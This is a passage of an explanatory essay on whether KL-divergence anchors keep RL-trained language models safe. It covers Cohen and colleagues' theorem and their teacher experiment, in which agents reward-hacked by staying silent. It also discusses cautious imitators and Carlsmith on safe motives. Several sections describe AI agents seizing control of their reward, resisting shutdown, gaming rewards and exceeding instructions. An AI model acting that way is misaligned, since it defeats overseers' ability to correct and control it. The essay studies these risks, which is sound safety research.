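Training agents also brought a different source of failure, in which the model learns from text that its current version would not quite have written. One run can take more than 20 turns, and parts of it may come from a slightly older copy of the model. The software that generates responses can also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model on them. In TMax, the terminal-using agent from Lambert's group, instability grew once runs passed 10 turns and was absent below 5.

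Developers have responded by limiting the gap between the model in training and the copy that generated the responses. The training of GLM-5 and Kimi leaves a token out of the update when the two models assign it probabilities that are too far apart. Like the clipping in OLMo 3, this anchors the model only to a recent copy of itself, so the total distance from the starting model can keep growing. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the KL from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, even though PPO limited every update.

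## Does the anchor still hold when the optimiser becomes stronger?

In theory, a KL anchor gives less protection against a stronger optimiser if the anchor is a model of trusted people and not the people themselves. In situations those people never faced, the model can't rule out actions they would never take, and a capable optimiser can find those actions and make them common. One small experiment with a language model supports part of this argument, but it didn't involve shutdown or correction. A more cautious anchor would solve the problem in theory, but nobody yet knows how to build one for a large model.

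### People and models of people

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL penalty may not enforce the rule in its title, as developers hope it will. The penalty compares the trained model with an imitator, a model that has learned to predict what trusted people do. The trained model can be close to this imitator without behaving as those people would.

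KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that if A is within a mile of B and B is within a mile of C, then A is within two miles of C. Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it 1 per cent of the time. Training an imitator minimises KL(people ‖ imitator), which here is only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks almost perfect. A fine-tuned model that copies the imitator exactly has a KL of zero from its anchor. Yet KL(fine-tuned model ‖ people) is infinite, because the model sometimes does something that the people never do. Cohen and colleagues show that this can happen however small the first two divergences are. Fine-tuning could also raise the action's probability from 1 per cent to about 36 per cent on a budget of 1 nat, as calculated earlier.

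### Why new situations loosen the anchor

Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that might describe how the people choose their actions. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. The imitator then raises the weight of programs that predict the people's actions well, and it predicts by taking the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

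Programs that have agreed on everything so far can disagree once something new happens. The imitator has no evidence about which of them is right, so it has to leave some probability on actions that the people it imitates would never take. It gives more probability to simple behaviour than to complicated behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, because a short program can describe them as searching for whatever earns the most reward and doing it. A reinforcement learning agent can then amplify the probability that the imitator gives to these policies.

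Their Theorem 1 makes this exact. Let ξ be the imitator, h the history so far, and U the agent's utility function, such as the sum of its rewards. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. For any target v below the best achievable expected utility, there is a policy π that exceeds v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) bits

K(·) is the length of the shortest program that computes what is in brackets, and ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gives to the history h. The constant d is the length of some fixed code for searching and updating beliefs. The paper also divides the sum by log 2, which is 1 here because logarithms are to base 2. The KL covers all the agent's remaining actions, under the observations that make the KL largest.

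For each program in the imitator's collection, the proof constructs a new one that behaves the same way until E happens, then pursues U. Describing this switch takes at most Δ bits, where Δ is the right-hand side of the bound, so the new program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the old one's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so earlier data can't separate them. When E happens, at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that pursue U, and making that behaviour certain adds at most Δ bits of KL divergence from the imitator.

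The limit on total KL does not grow with the number of actions. If Δ were 100 bits, the total KL would be at most about 69 nats, whether the agent took a hundred actions or a million. Over a million actions, that averages less than 0.0001 nats per action, which would look negligible in a training log. The agent can also leave its KL budget unused by copying the imitator until something new happens.

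The last term, K(v · ξ(h)), is the hardest to interpret. The probability of a long history is a tiny number with many digits, which could take a long program to compute. But one can choose v to make the product a round number, though this slightly lowers the guaranteed utility.

The theorem shows only that a high-reward policy exists within the budget. This is dangerous only if nearly maximal reward requires bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure its reward permanently by taking control of the process that sets it and stopping people from interfering. This would include resisting shutdown. If accepting shutdown did not reduce the agent's reward, the theorem would give no reason to expect resistance.

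### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of human data the imitator learns from doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only because it already contains more of the simple events, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe and K(E) rises.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including log t and log log t. Their proof uses the event "the clock has reached step T". However much time has passed, some later step number, such as a large power of ten, has a short description. The KL budget at which such an agent is safe therefore hardly grows with the data.

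This result is weaker in practice than it sounds, because the next simple event may be a long way off. After two million steps, "step ten million" is easy to describe, but an agent that stops at step three million will never reach it. For the practical case, Cohen and colleagues rely on an analogy with self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets and still keep encountering road conditions that nobody has recorded.

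Cohen and colleagues also considered whether KL is the wrong measure, and found that an obvious alternative, total variation distance, is worse. It measures how much probability has moved between outcomes, regardless of how unlikely each outcome was before. An agent could therefore stay within a modest limit while doing, in a few per cent of cases, something that the people imitated by the anchor never do. They prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even if the anchor is a perfect copy of the people. With a KL limit and a perfect copy, the agent can't take an action that the people never take.

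### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether this happens in a real system, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's anchor. A classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

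They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a weight that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. This is roughly what one would expect when a strategy incurs the penalty once, at the start, but earns reward with every reply. If switching to it adds 15 nats of KL divergence and 10 units of reward over the conversation, the switch is worthwhile at any penalty weight β below about 0.67.

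They therefore built a limit into the agent itself, so that its KL over a whole conversation could not exceed a set budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. The 10-nat results therefore cover only the three agents that trained successfully, and don't show how often training succeeds.

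The agents with a KL budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. If the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, so an agent collects 0.5 for each empty exchange. These agents used much of their budget in the first few turns, where silence was still unlikely under the base model, Mixtral. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the KL. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more exchanges into the 256 tokens. The agents with 10 nats used their budget in the same way but didn't have enough to make silence reliable.

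GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, and usually preferred the less optimised teacher:

| Comparison | Share judging the less optimised teacher better | Share judging it more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Longer conversations did not reduce the problem. Cohen and colleagues trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets. Although this halved the KL available per token, the share of empty teacher responses stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats, because more of the conversation came after the switch. They advise developers to consider total KL rather than KL per token.

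The researchers also doubt that real teachers behave like this in even one conversation in 22,000. If they are right, an agent that always behaves this way would have a KL divergence of more than 10 nats from real teachers, since ln 22,000 is about 10. The agents with 10 nats would then be further from real teachers than from the model of them. This is a guess about the training text, and it's less convincing for agents that were silent only some of the time.

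The experiment is good evidence that an optimiser can use a modest budget to push a base model into a simple pattern and keep it there, but weaker evidence about powerful optimisers. The trained part of the agent was a single layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations, and the comparison varied the budget, not the agent's ability. The experiment also didn't test whether reward-maximising policies are simple. Cohen and colleagues think silence, which is simple, probably earned close to the maximum reward, but they point out that the high reward isn't what makes it simple. A policy that had learned to control its own reward would be a better test, but they say today's models and training are too weak to produce one.

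### Whether real imitators are this humble

The theorem depends on an imitator that becomes less certain in new situations, but real neural networks may become more certain. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate expert demonstrations in simulated robot-control tasks, such as opening a door with a mechanical hand. The networks predicted an average action and a variance around it. The variance collapsed towards zero away from the demonstrations, where the networks should have been least certain.

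An anchor like this is too tight in new situations, where the imitator's guesses are poor. For these networks, the penalty for a given departure from the predicted action grows with the inverse of the variance, so if the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1, the penalty becomes about a hundred times larger. Rudner and colleagues found that this held agents to the poor guesses and made training slow and unstable. Replacing the network with a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its data led to much better results.

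If language models failed in the same way, the KL penalty would keep a trained model close to whatever its reference happened to predict about an unfamiliar shutdown order, whether that was acceptance or resistance. But language models may fail differently, because the robot networks learned from a few demonstrations and chose continuous movements, while a language model learns from vast amounts of text and spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens. Mixtral clearly left enough probability on silence for the agents to exploit. Both failures weaken the hope about human text, because the anchor doesn't reflect what people would have done in either case.

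Today's training methods also differ from the one in the theorem. In the version published under the same title a year later, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still write that all leading language models are anchored to a purely predictive model. In practice the anchor is often the SFT model, and many recent recipes have no KL penalty. The theorem gives no reason to think those recipes are safer, since they only remove a weak restraint.

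In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter raised a different objection, that staying close to human behaviour works only until you want an AI to do something people can't do. Another replied that if we can tell what deserves reward in a new situation, we can probably also tell what normal behaviour would look like there. The answer was that we can judge what deserves reward in more situations than we can judge what normal behaviour would be. For example, a person can reasonably reward a system for curing malaria even if some of the steps make no sense as things that person might do.

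That seems right, and it means the anchor limits performance even when it works. Cohen and colleagues concede this, describing their goal as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance rather than the best possible. The limit may matter less for deference, since people can already accept a shutdown order.

A third commenter compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In both cases an optimiser searches within a small permitted distance for a way to exploit a flaw in a learned model. The commenter suggested also checking whether a high-level summary of the output looks normal, though nobody in the discussion had tried this. A teacher who never speaks would stand out in a summary even if most tokens were individually likely.

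### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed repair changes how the imitator handles uncertainty. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed an imitator that takes an action only as often as every plausible hypothesis about the people would allow. It works as follows:

- It ranks its hypotheses by weight, and drops any whose weight is less than a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the likelier ones.
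- It gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it.
- These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks a person to choose.

Suppose two hypotheses remain. Under one, the people accept a correction 95 per cent of the time and resist 5 per cent. Under the other, they accept 99.9 per cent and resist 0.1 per cent. The cautious imitator accepts 95 per cent of the time, resists 0.1 per cent, and asks for help the other 4.9 per cent. An ordinary imitator that gave the hypotheses equal weight would resist about 2.6 per cent of the time, so an optimiser would need far less KL to make resistance common.

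As long as the true description of the people is among the remaining hypotheses, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Any policy's KL from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its KL from the people, so a budget of b nats from the imitator also keeps the policy within b nats of the people. The failure of the triangle inequality had ruled out this guarantee before. If the people would never do something, the imitator gives it zero probability, and no policy with a finite KL budget can do it. Setting α to a hundredth of the true hypothesis's initial weight keeps that hypothesis in the set forever with at least 99 per cent probability.

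Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as moving from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The imitator would be useless if it asked for help all the time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probabilities of asking, each cubed, have a finite expected sum over an infinite lifetime, so requests become rarer. But with two possible actions, an initial weight of one in a thousand on the truth, and α at one in 100,000, their upper bound on that sum is about 5 × 10¹⁹, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any system will run.

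In a toy example, the imitator did much better than this limit. It learned to pick restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million hypotheses about the human agent's choices. A client would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator asked for help about 487 times on average over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

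This is hard to apply to a language model. Training normally produces one network, not a ranked collection of hypotheses about the people who wrote the text. The collection must also include the true description of those people, which is unrealistic for any actual person, and choosing α requires an estimate of that description's initial weight. A developer could train several networks and take the lowest probability among them, but they might all miss the same possibility. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility.

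Small disagreements between the networks also add up over a long text. If the networks' lowest probabilities sum to 99 per cent at each token, leaving a 1 per cent chance of asking for help, the imitator would finish a 500-token response without asking less than 1 per cent of the time. A policy that never asked would have a KL of at least 5 nats from the imitator, even before any reward influenced it.

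*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a version that developers can already run on existing models. The algorithm draws a response from one of several models at random, then compares the probabilities that all the models give it. It is likely to keep the response if they roughly agree, and it returns nothing if it has kept no response after R attempts. The chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average for the safest s models, and the developer chooses s without needing to know which models those are. When s and R are both 1, the rule is the same as the cautious imitator's, applied to whole responses, so each response appears with the lowest probability that any model gives it. The main difficulty is also the same. Even harmless language models may rarely agree on a long response, and the algorithm then returns nothing. It also needs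 at least some models that are already safe, so it can't produce deference that none of them has.

Caution can also be built into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to avoid overrating responses. Policies trained with the original reward model performed much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the pessimistic model performed better without the penalty, even though they moved far from the reference. A large KL therefore doesn't always indicate damage. But the test measured how often a policy's responses beat others, and a pessimistic reward would protect deference only if it also gave resistance lower scores.

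### Whether safe motives have to be human-like

All of these proposals assume that safety comes from staying close to trusted behaviour. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions how human-like an AI's motivations must be for it to be safe. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training gives AIs a messy set of alien drives and that this would be fatal in a superintelligence.

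Carlsmith accepts that an AI's drives may well be alien, and that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals could be disastrous if it pursued them hard enough. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, and he counts resisting shutdown as unsafe. Such an AI has to reject unsafe options like resisting shutdown when it has them, but it could do so for reasons that no human has.

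His example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If honesty would have kept the AI safe, schmonesty might too, provided the two still agree in the situations the AI meets. He compares this to recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs, which a classifier can do well without seeing cats as people do. Errors in the classifier's concept matter much more when it is used to produce the most cat-like image possible, because optimisation selects for images where the concept is wrong.

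On this view, a model could drift a long way from human text and still accept correction. But the comparison with cats helps less when training rewards resistance. The optimiser then puts the motive to accept shutdown under the kind of pressure that Carlsmith says a classifier handles badly, which is closer to designing adversarial images than to taking new photographs. He also discusses a related problem, in which an AI pursuing a long-term goal under constraints finds a harmful route that the constraints don't quite forbid, and notes that this can happen even when the constraints are human-like.

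Human-like motives aren't enough for deference either. Carlsmith observes that AIs that have resisted shutdown or deceived people so far have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task. The agents in the July 2026 incident also acted for understandable reasons, and they still went outside their instructions.

He does see one clear advantage in human-likeness, since people can better predict what a human-like system will do in a new situation. Alien motives make it harder to tell from tests whether a model will still accept shutdown when resisting could succeed, and harder to notice if it is only pretending to cooperate. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives to turn down power. He wants developers to use earlier systems to find an alternative.
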